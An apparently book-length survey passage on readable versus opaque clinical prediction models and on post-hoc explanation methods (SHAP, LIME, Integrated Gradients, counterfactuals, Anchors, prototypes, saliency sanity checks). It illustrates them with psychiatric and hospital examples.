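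Twenty years later, the additive model of Caruana and colleagues learned the asthma pattern again. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive treatment explains these patterns too.

Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because the hospitals had treated the test patients in the same way, and a model scores better on those patients if it rates asthma as low risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under the usual care. The model needs repair only if a hospital uses it to decide whom to treat.

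The readable model showed the pattern, but doctors had to supply the reason for it. Someone also has to notice that a rule is odd, and the one about chest pain went unnoticed for two decades. Correcting the model is partly guesswork too. An expert can redraw the asthma graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the right amount depends on how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, and hospitals had left few of them without it.

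### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that researchers should stop pairing opaque models with explanations wherever a mistake could do serious harm. Her first argument is that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a clinician cannot tell whether her patient is one of them.

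An explanation can also reach the same answers as the model from different inputs, so agreement on the output is not enough. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she used, so a second model built to explain the first could imitate its predictions well by using race. A judge would then wrongly conclude that the first model used race.

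Rudin also points out that clinicians and judges know things that are not in the database, and with an opaque score they can't tell how much to adjust for them. Longer input forms are also more likely to contain errors. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 4% for the four-input depression model above.

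These are good reasons to prefer a readable model when one is available. Rudin also argues that someone who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the model. That doesn't follow, because researchers can test a model's predictions on new patients without explaining any of them, as defenders of post-hoc explanation emphasize. She concedes that explanations sometimes expose faults. In one study, a neural network that read chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which was printed on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin writes that even an explained black box would have revealed this.

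### Does readability cost accuracy?

Much of the argument depends on Rudin's claim that readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful inputs, such as age or a blood test. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and fitting the models again.

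Rudin's best-known example is a three-rule model that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool. But as she explains, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owners published it. The comparison is a strong case against paying for a secret formula, but it doesn't test whether complex models are more accurate.

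Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When data come from a limited number of patients, there is no clear best model, and many models that work quite differently will predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She suspects this is often the case, but admits that the simple model may be very hard to find.

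Caruana and colleagues compared both kinds of model on the same patients. Their AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The first three models are readable, at least in form. Caruana and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the test set sizes allow rough estimates. About 470 of the 4,352 pneumonia patients in the test set died, which gives each score a margin of about 0.02 either way. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise than that, but the pneumonia scores still do not show which model is best. The readmission test set had 100,823 patients, so the margin there is only about 0.006. Logistic regression is clearly worse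 than boosting on this task, by 0.03, because it fits only straight lines. The additive models, which are also readable but can fit curves, make up almost all of the difference.

In the Welsh records, the most direct recent comparison in child mental health, the AUC of logistic regression was also 0.03 below that of boosting, with overlapping intervals. An additive model would be worth trying on those records before accepting an opaque one. But the gap can be wider. On another set of pneumonia patients in the 1990s project, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

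Two recent pieces make more confident claims than these figures justify, and neither tests them. Hackstadt writes that research has found the trade-off to be fairly small in clinical settings, or has rejected it altogether. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, take nearly the opposite view of mental health screening, writing that rules and decision trees lack the predictive power for complex data.

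Kandala and colleagues' argument is stronger for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but she proposes building networks that classify by comparison. In one design, the network picks out typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and classifies a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble them. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder to train. Kandala and colleagues describe ProtoDep, which applies the idea to text by comparing a person's social media posts with representative examples of depressive behaviour.

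These comparisons are part of the model's calculation, so they are not post-hoc, but they are only partly readable. The network learns what counts as a resemblance, and a radiologist shown two matching patches would not know in what respect they match. Joyce and colleagues' compromise uses an opaque method to extract features from a scan and a readable model to make the diagnosis, so clinicians can at least name the features. Doctors' notes can go through a similar step, and the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues included summaries of them among its inputs.

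The evidence on whether more complex models predict better from brain recordings is mixed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) observed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that linear models typically predicted about as well as nonlinear ones in many applications. In Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's later study of ADHD, the small neural network beat the standard classifier by about seven percentage points on children who were not in the training data. But the network used the raw signal, while the classifier used only the strength of each frequency band, so the difference may have come as much from the data as from the model.

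### How a readable model misleads

A person who reads a model's own weights cannot be misled about what the model computes, but may still be misled about the patients. Imagine two questionnaire scales. The first measures depression, s, but also picks up some people's habit of agreeing with whatever a form asks, d. The second measures only the habit:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best linear rule subtracts the second scale from the first, because x₁ − x₂ = s. A patient with a depression level of 6 and an agreeing habit of 3 scores 9 on the first scale and 3 on the second, and subtraction recovers the 6. The weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size. The second scale is in the model only to remove the effect of the agreeing habit from the first, and the habit has nothing to do with depression. But in a logistic regression, the second scale would have an odds ratio below 1, and a psychiatrist might wrongly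 conclude that agreeing with forms protects people from depression.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in brain recordings, where one channel might record a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another only the heartbeat. In a second example, they simulated two groups that differed on the first channel but not on the second. The first channel alone had a correlation of 0.83 with group membership, and the second 0.04. The best combination of the two channels had a correlation of 0.92, and it gave the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

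Statisticians call an input like the second channel a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a general formula for the weights. If the second channel records the noise at strength d₂, and the first records the signal at strength a₁ and the noise at strength d₁, the best weights are

w₁ = 1/a₁ and w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂)

The more weakly the second questionnaire registers the agreeing habit, the larger its negative weight has to be. At half strength, the weight would be −2. The paper concludes that such cases refute the belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin among those who hold it. This is a little unfair to Rudin, who says explicitly that she means understanding how a model works, not how the world works. The weights 1 and −1 do show how the model works. But many researchers read weights as facts about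 a disorder, and the paper's objection is decisive against that reading.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to calculate how each input varies with the model's output. In the questionnaire example, the output is s. The first scale varies with s, but the second does not, so its value is zero. Brain researchers now use this calculation routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. A researcher who wants to know where a disorder shows up in the brain needs these values, but a developer needs the weights, because deleting the second scale would make the predictions worse even though its value is zero.

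Switching to an opaque model and explaining it does not avoid the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the patients and measures how much accuracy falls, ranked the informative input higher but also gave the suppressor some importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the problem extends to other common explanation methods. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), this undermines checking a model against expert knowledge, because a good model may rely on an input that no expert would expect. The problem also affects counterfactual explanations, which may recommend changing something that has no effect on the patient's illness.

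All these examples are simulated or constructed. They show that a large weight can be meaningless by itself, but not how often that happens in clinical data.

### When to choose which

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to enforce and would at least make developers try readable models. Neither rule works if developers make only a token effort, such as fitting a logistic regression without nonlinear terms to data that clearly need them.

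A readable model is the better choice when the inputs have clinical meanings, when clinicians often know relevant facts missing from the record, and when past treatment may have distorted the outcomes, as it did for asthma. It is also safer when nobody can quickly check the output. Most prediction from psychiatric records meets all these conditions. However, a readable model only helps if it is small enough to read and someone with clinical knowledge reads it.

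An opaque model is easier to justify when the data are raw scans, recordings or text, and when it is clearly more accurate on patients from other clinics by a margin that would change decisions. Hackstadt would give hospitals both models when they differ in accuracy, and notes that some researchers prefer a rigorously validated black box to a readable model that has been tested less. That preference is reasonable, because a readable rule that fails on new patients is of no use to them. An opaque model is also more acceptable when the stakes are low. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that the field grew up on tasks such as recognising handwriting, where an occasional mistake does little harm. A program that sorts a clinic's post could reasonably be opaque. For the Welsh referral tool, the gain in AUC is too small and uncertain to justify giving up a model that social workers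 could read.

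## Producing an explanation after the model is trained

A clinic that has chosen an opaque model still has to choose a method of explaining it. Some methods divide a patient's score among the inputs. Others look for a change that would alter the score, a rule that is enough to produce it, or other patients whose data the model handles similarly. All of these methods depend on settings that developers choose and readers rarely see. Changing a setting can change the explanation even when the model, the patient and the score stay the same.

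### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method behind the adolescent clinic's chart. SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. It treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the patient's score and a base value as the winnings. The method takes the trained model, one patient's record and some other patients' records for comparison, and returns one number for each input.

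To find an input's number, the software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the prediction changes when that input joins. The change may depend on which inputs are already there, so the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

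Imagine two models that predict depression from only poor sleep and low mood:

| Patient's problems | Risk in the interacting model | Risk in the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Poor sleep alone | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Low mood alone | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The patient has both poor sleep and low mood. In the interacting model, poor sleep raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20 if it is added first, and from 0.30 to 0.60 if it is added after low mood. The contribution of sleep is the average of these two increases, 0.10 and 0.30, which is 0.20. Low mood raises the risk by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its contribution is 0.30. The two contributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the base value of 0.10 and the patient's score of 0.60.

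In the additive model, poor sleep adds 0.20 and low mood adds 0.30 in either order, so the two charts are identical. But if the patient slept well, the predicted risk would fall to 0.30 in the interacting model and only to 0.40 in the additive one. A psychiatrist might read the bar for sleep as the amount the score would drop without the sleep problem. That reading is correct for the additive model, but in the interacting model the score would drop by 0.30 rather than the 0.20 shown.

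When the two problems occur together, the interacting model adds 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20 beyond their separate effects, while the additive model adds nothing. Shapley values split that 0.20 equally between sleep and mood, so the chart doesn't show that it came from the combination. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes extra numbers, called Shapley residuals, that can capture such interactions, but the usual bar chart leaves them out.

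Real models have far more inputs. The Welsh model had 158, which can form more than 10⁴⁷ sets, so software samples the sets or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. One method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the predictions for different sets.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input one additive number, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the score, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. The proof only settles how to divide the score once v(S), the score using only the inputs in S, is known for every set S. It does not make SHAP the correct explanation, as developers sometimes assume. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide what to put in their place.

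### The patients used for comparison

In the example, a missing problem meant a patient without that problem. Suppose the developers instead compare the patient with a teenager who has low mood but sleeps well. In the interacting model, the base value becomes 0.30, sleep gets 0.30 and low mood gets 0, because the two teenagers do not differ in mood.

Both charts are accurate. One shows why the patient's risk is higher than a healthy teenager's, and the other shows why it is higher than that of someone whose mood is already low. SHAP software often averages over a background sample of people. Most symptoms will get long bars if that sample comes from a school, but the same symptoms may get short ones if it comes from an inpatient ward, where nearly everyone has them. Researchers should report the comparison group with the chart, just as laboratories report a reference range with a blood test.

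### Questionnaire items that rise and fall together

A harder choice arises when inputs are correlated, as questionnaire items usually are. Suppose a model uses only one item, "feeling down", and predicts a risk of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no". The questionnaire also includes "feeling hopeless", which the model does not use. Half of the patients say yes to each item, and 90% give the same answer to both. The average prediction is 0.35, and a patient who says yes to both items has a predicted risk of 0.60.

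An *interventional* calculation replaces a missing answer with answers from all patients, regardless of this patient's other answers. Feeling down gets the whole difference of 0.25, and feeling hopeless gets zero. A *conditional* calculation uses only patients who match on the answers already known. Of those who feel hopeless, 90% also feel down, so knowing only that this patient feels hopeless raises the expected prediction to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55. Averaging over both orders of adding the two answers gives 0.15 to feeling down and 0.10 to feeling hopeless, although the model doesn't use that second answer.

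*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that conditional values can mislead. But the interventional calculation is also flawed, because it mixes answers from different people. It may run the model on an artificial case, such as someone who feels hopeless and suicidal but reports no low mood. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these cases for two correlated inputs, and some fall well outside the model's training data. The model's outputs for those cases are guesses, which then affect the values in the chart. Cinà and colleagues recommend excluding such cases from approximate SHAP calculations.

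Researchers disagree about which calculation to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommended the interventional one for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues preferred the conditional one for risk management because the interventional one relies on artificial cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. The conditional calculation, for example, needs an additional model of how the inputs relate to one another.

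Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the application. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the model used, which calls for interventional values. Conditional values better suit a biologist looking for genes involved in a disease, who wants to know which measurements carry information, even if the model used only one from a correlated group. By the same reasoning, a developer who suspects that the clinic's model uses postcode needs interventional values. Conditional values could help her if she suspects that the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, when ethnicity is not among its inputs.

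For a psychiatrist reading a SHAP chart for one patient, interventional values seem the safer default because they give no credit to an item the model ignores. Many charts are not labeled with the kind of value they show, and the name SHAP is used for both. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but to simplify the calculation they proposed assuming that inputs are independent, which gives interventional values. When a model relies heavily on mood, the credit may be spread over the nine items of a mood scale, so that none looks important. Developers can avoid this by treating the whole scale as one input.

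### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model that is meant to approximate the opaque one only for cases similar to a particular patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

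The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record by switching some of its items off at random. It runs the opaque model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

ξ(x) = argmin_g [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

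Here f is the opaque model, x is the patient's data, z is an altered copy of that data, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which items the copy kept. L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies. D is the distance between a copy and the original data, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Ω keeps the explanation short, usually by limiting it to a fixed number of inputs.

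The two depression models show the effect of σ. If σ is very large, all four combinations of sleep and mood get equal weight, and LIME gives sleep 0.20 and mood 0.30 for both models, as SHAP did. If σ is small, the patient with neither problem gets little weight, because that patient differs from this one in two respects. Each number is then the drop in the score from removing one problem, which is 0.30 for sleep and 0.40 for mood in the interacting model but still 0.20 and 0.30 in the additive one. The psychiatrist could now tell the models apart, but the interacting model's numbers add up to 0.70, more than the 0.50 being explained. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because it chooses its weights by rule of thumb and so loses the property that the numbers add up to the score being explained, but a clinician who wants to know the effect of one change may prefer the numbers from a small σ.

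The size of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Suppose a model's predicted risk falls steadily from 0.60 at five hours of sleep to 0.20 at eight, then climbs to 0.30 at ten hours and stays there. For a patient who sleeps nine hours, a straight line fitted to the predictions for eight, nine and ten hours rises by 0.05 per hour, which makes more sleep look harmful, while a line fitted to every hour from five to thirteen falls by about 0.03 per hour, which makes it look protective. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) shows the same reversal on a single curve. Because the curve is not straight, no neighbourhood size is correct for all purposes.

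Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear explanation may be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even for cases similar to the patient's. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing users the result, which would be a useful warning in any clinic. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the explanation also introduces uncertainty. The copies are random, so a second run can produce somewhat different numbers.

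LIME can still find gross errors. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied partly on the words "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. A model that reads psychiatric notes could similarly rely on the letterhead of a specialist clinic. A developer would notice the letterhead at once in a list of influential words, whichever neighbourhood she had chosen.

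### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a quicker calculation based on gradients. For one image or recording, it gives each pixel or moment a value that shows how much a slight change there would move the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered to a network's choice of label, and Vahid and colleagues later used them for their heatmaps of brain activity in children with ADHD.

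A gradient-based saliency map shows how much the score would change if an input changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to the score. Suppose a network's predicted risk rises by 0.03 for each missed day of school up to ten days, then stays flat. For a patient who has missed 20 days, one day more or less makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. A saliency map would show nothing for school absence, even though it adds 0.30 to the patient's predicted risk.

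Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to correct this. The user first picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's input x, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

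With a baseline of no missed days, the gradient is 0.03 for the first half of the path and zero for the second. The average is 0.015, and multiplying it by 20 days gives the missing 0.30. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually get within 5% of the exact sum, and advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

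Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the lower of two inputs. In psychiatry, this could be a score equal to the lower of a patient's ratings for distress and impairment, with a baseline of zero for both. If distress is 1 and impairment is 3, the score is 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to distress, because distress is the lower rating at every step along the straight line from the baseline to the patient's ratings. Shapley values attribute half to each rating, because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

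The choice of baseline matters here as much as the choice of comparison patients does for SHAP. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that any input close to zero gets almost no credit when the baseline is zero, even if the network depends on it heavily. On a common type of MRI scan, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain look nearly black. These spaces are larger on average in people with schizophrenia, but a heatmap with a black baseline would leave them almost blank. The paper suggests that a baseline suitable for every input may not exist.

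*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. A reading can therefore get a high value because it is unusual or because the network is sensitive to it. The heatmap shows only the product of the two factors, so displaying them separately would help a developer work out why a reading got a high value.

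As with the highlighted kidney, a heatmap shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease in people with diabetes, the edges of the lesions had positive values and the interiors had negative ones. They infer that the network focuses on the boundary, but it could be responding to colour, contrast or shape there. They concede that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

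### Counterfactuals and possible patients

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* presents it as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's workings. The software takes in the patient's record x and a target score y′, then searches for an altered record x′ that reaches the target with the least change:

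argmin_x′ max_λ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The λ grows during the search until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes, dividing each by how much that input typically varies among patients:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of patients' values from the middle one. This way of adding up changes favours altering a few inputs rather than nudging all of them. (It needs adjusting for rare yes-or-no inputs. If fewer than half of the patients have ever self-harmed, the MAD for self-harm is zero.)

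Suppose the clinic labels any depression risk above 0.35 as high. In the interacting model, the patient with both problems would no longer be labelled high-risk if either one went away. In the additive model, only removing low mood would be enough, because removing poor sleep still leaves a risk of 0.40. A counterfactual can therefore distinguish these two models, while a SHAP chart cannot. However, it does not show how the risk behaves for other inputs, and a single counterfactual may leave out other changes that would produce the same result, so the paper recommends offering several.

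Without constraints, the search can produce nonsense. The 2017 paper describes a test on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade-point average and entrance exam score. The search looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With the simplest measure of distance, it proposed fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. With race restricted to 0 or 1, it proposed a previous grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. The measure did not account for grade-point averages covering a much smaller range than exam scores. Dividing each change by the spread of that input solved the problem.

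A combination of values can be impossible in a real patient even when each value is plausible on its own. In another test, on women's diabetes risk, the researchers kept every input within the range seen in the training data. According to one explanation, a woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. This would require her insulin to change while her glucose, weight and everything else stayed the same. In psychiatry, a search might remove a patient's hopelessness but leave her suicidal thoughts, or erase an earlier suicide attempt, which no treatment can undo. Banerjee's method of switching inputs on and off could create unrealistic records in the same way. It could only vary yes-or-no inputs, so it never tested the effect of age, which the model also used.

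The paper reasonably argues that counterfactuals can ignore causes because a person can still use them to check the record for mistakes. If a patient learns that his score depends on a record of six missed days of school, but he missed only one, he can have the record corrected. The paper also accepts that clinicians may need a causal model to choose a treatment. Clinicians also cannot infer that an input is irrelevant just because the counterfactual left it unchanged. In the law school test, the final counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, even though the same network had scored them all.

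### Rules that are enough for the prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a method that looks for conditions under which the model's answer stays the same. An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the patient and holds the prediction in place even when the other inputs change. Formally, a rule A is an anchor if

E[ 1(f(z) = f(x)) | A(z) = 1 ] ≥ τ

The rule's *precision* is the share of altered records z satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same prediction as for the patient x. Precision must be at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The rule's *coverage* is the proportion of all sampled records to which it applies.

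The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each of the patient's characteristics, and keeps the one that seems to give the highest precision. When candidates are close, it tests them on more altered records. It repeats these steps until the rule's precision is above 95% with enough statistical confidence. To alter a record in tabular data, the software holds the rule's conditions fixed and copies all the remaining values from one other record.

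With the cut-off at 0.35, low mood alone is an anchor in the additive model, because the risk is high with or without poor sleep. In the interacting model, the rule normally needs both low mood and poor sleep. But if the altered records came from an insomnia clinic where 96% of patients sleep badly, low mood alone would pass the test in that model too, because nearly every record with low mood would also have poor sleep. The rule would fail for patients of a general clinic, so an anchor needs a named comparison group as much as a SHAP chart does.

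Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors partly because readers of a LIME explanation cannot tell which other patients it applies to. An anchor is a rule that applies only to patients who meet its conditions, so its limits are clear. For patients close to the cut-off, the rule may have to be so long that it applies to hardly anyone else. An anchor also does not show how high the risk is or what would lower it.

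An anchor's precision measures how consistently the model makes the same prediction when the anchor's conditions are met, but readers can easily mistake it for the model's accuracy. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021), which applied several methods to health records, shows a one-condition anchor for a prediction of death, with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. This precision means that the model predicted death for 96% of the sampled records that met the condition, not that 96% of such patients died. A model that predicted death for everyone would have anchors with perfect precision, however many patients survived.

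### Comparison with similar patients

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that doctors often support a treatment plan by citing earlier cases, and describes a similar method for neural networks. A network turns each patient's record into a list of internal numbers before it makes a prediction. Software can then display the past patients whose numbers are closest to the current patient's. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) introduces SimplEx, which goes further by expressing a patient as a weighted mixture of examples from a chosen collection.

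Other systems choose a few *prototypes*, or typical cases, and compare every patient with them. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a hypothetical survival model that predicts intermediate risk for a patient who resembles both someone who died early and someone who lived moderately long. The paper recommends using real patients as prototypes so clinicians can look at their records. This would be hard to do safely in psychiatry, because a detailed history may identify a person even without a name. Cinà and colleagues also warn that explanations can reveal whether someone's data were used in training.

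These comparisons show which patients the model treats alike, but not why. Two teenagers may be neighbours because they have the same symptoms, or because the same clinician wrote both sets of notes. The neighbours' outcomes are also weak evidence. If three of a patient's five nearest neighbours later attempted suicide, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 15% to 95%. A psychiatrist would probably remember the three cases better than the interval. The choice of which patients to search matters too, because the software always returns the nearest ones, even if none is similar.

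*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) distinguishes prototypes added after training from those built into the model, as in the bird-recognising networks that Rudin favours. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the first of these networks, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). The network measures resemblance by computing the distance between each learned prototype and every patch of its internal version of the image, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes.

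ProtoPNet's arithmetic can be inspected, but its heatmaps can still mislead. A heatmap marks the matching part of the image, which suggests that the network compared, for example, two birds' heads. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) showed that a match in such networks draws on the entire image, and introduced a design that restricts each match to a real part. With the original design, a heatmap over the hippocampus in a brain scan would not show that the network had matched the hippocampus.

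### Three explanations of one hospital alarm

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) applied three of these methods to one model, then asked nurses and physicians to rate the resulting explanations. The model is a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions. It uses 55 inputs measured repeatedly over time to predict whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The cases the raters saw were synthetic, made by altering real patients' records, and all were high-risk, with scores in the top 5%.

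For Integrated Gradients, the baseline was the median of 100 training cases. For counterfactuals, they used a method called CoMTE, which swaps in as few whole inputs as possible from 100 real cases until the score drops below the line. Each swapped series of readings is therefore one that a patient really had, though the combination may not be. The published examples are:

| Method | Explanation | Question it answers |
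|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Delivered oxygen at 25.8 hours raised the risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average reading did | Which readings account for the difference from a typical case? |
| CoMTE | The alarm would stop with a lower heart rate, lower breathing rate, less delivered oxygen and higher blood pressure | What change would cancel the alarm? |
| Anchors | Lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours, with delivered oxygen above 21%, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92 at 25.8 hours, is enough for the alarm | Which readings keep the alarm on, whatever the others are? |

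The lists overlap, but lactate is in the rule and not the counterfactual, while blood pressure is in the counterfactual and not the rule. The rule and the counterfactual are still consistent, because a reading can help keep an alarm on without being part of the smallest change that would turn it off. Brown and colleagues also rescaled the Integrated Gradients values, so a clinician could compare the values with each other but could not add them up to get the risk.

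All three explanations include delivered oxygen. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so a higher figure means that staff were already giving the patient extra. The model links extra oxygen to danger, just as the pneumonia model linked asthma to safety, because both learned from what clinicians had done. The counterfactual correctly shows that less oxygen would help lower the score, but a nurse who turned the oxygen down for that reason could kill the patient.

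## Checking whether the explanation matches the model

The nurse who turned down the oxygen would have misread an accurate explanation. Explanations can also misdescribe the model. An unfaithful chart can still look plausible, so developers have to test explanations against the model. Researchers developed most of these tests before 2023. Each test can expose one kind of unfaithful explanation, but none can prove that an explanation is faithful.

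### Randomise the model's weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so a heatmap that reflected its learning should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomising image-recognition networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until they had erased everything the networks had learned. After each step, they redrew the heatmaps and calculated their rank correlation with the originals, which is 1 when both put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. A method fails this test if its heatmaps stay much the same.

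Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer to highlight regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture without access to the model. Nobody had noticed the fault by eye because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird".

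Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several layers, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, soon bore no relation to the originals. The bird's outline can survive even if the gradients are meaningless, because the method multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, and with a black baseline that distance is the brightness of the image itself. A radiologist looking at a heatmap without signs could therefore see convincing anatomy even if the network's weights were random.

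Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until each had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The 2023 survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes both tests for brain-imaging models but warns that the shuffled-label test is extremely slow, because a network takes a long time to memorise random labels.

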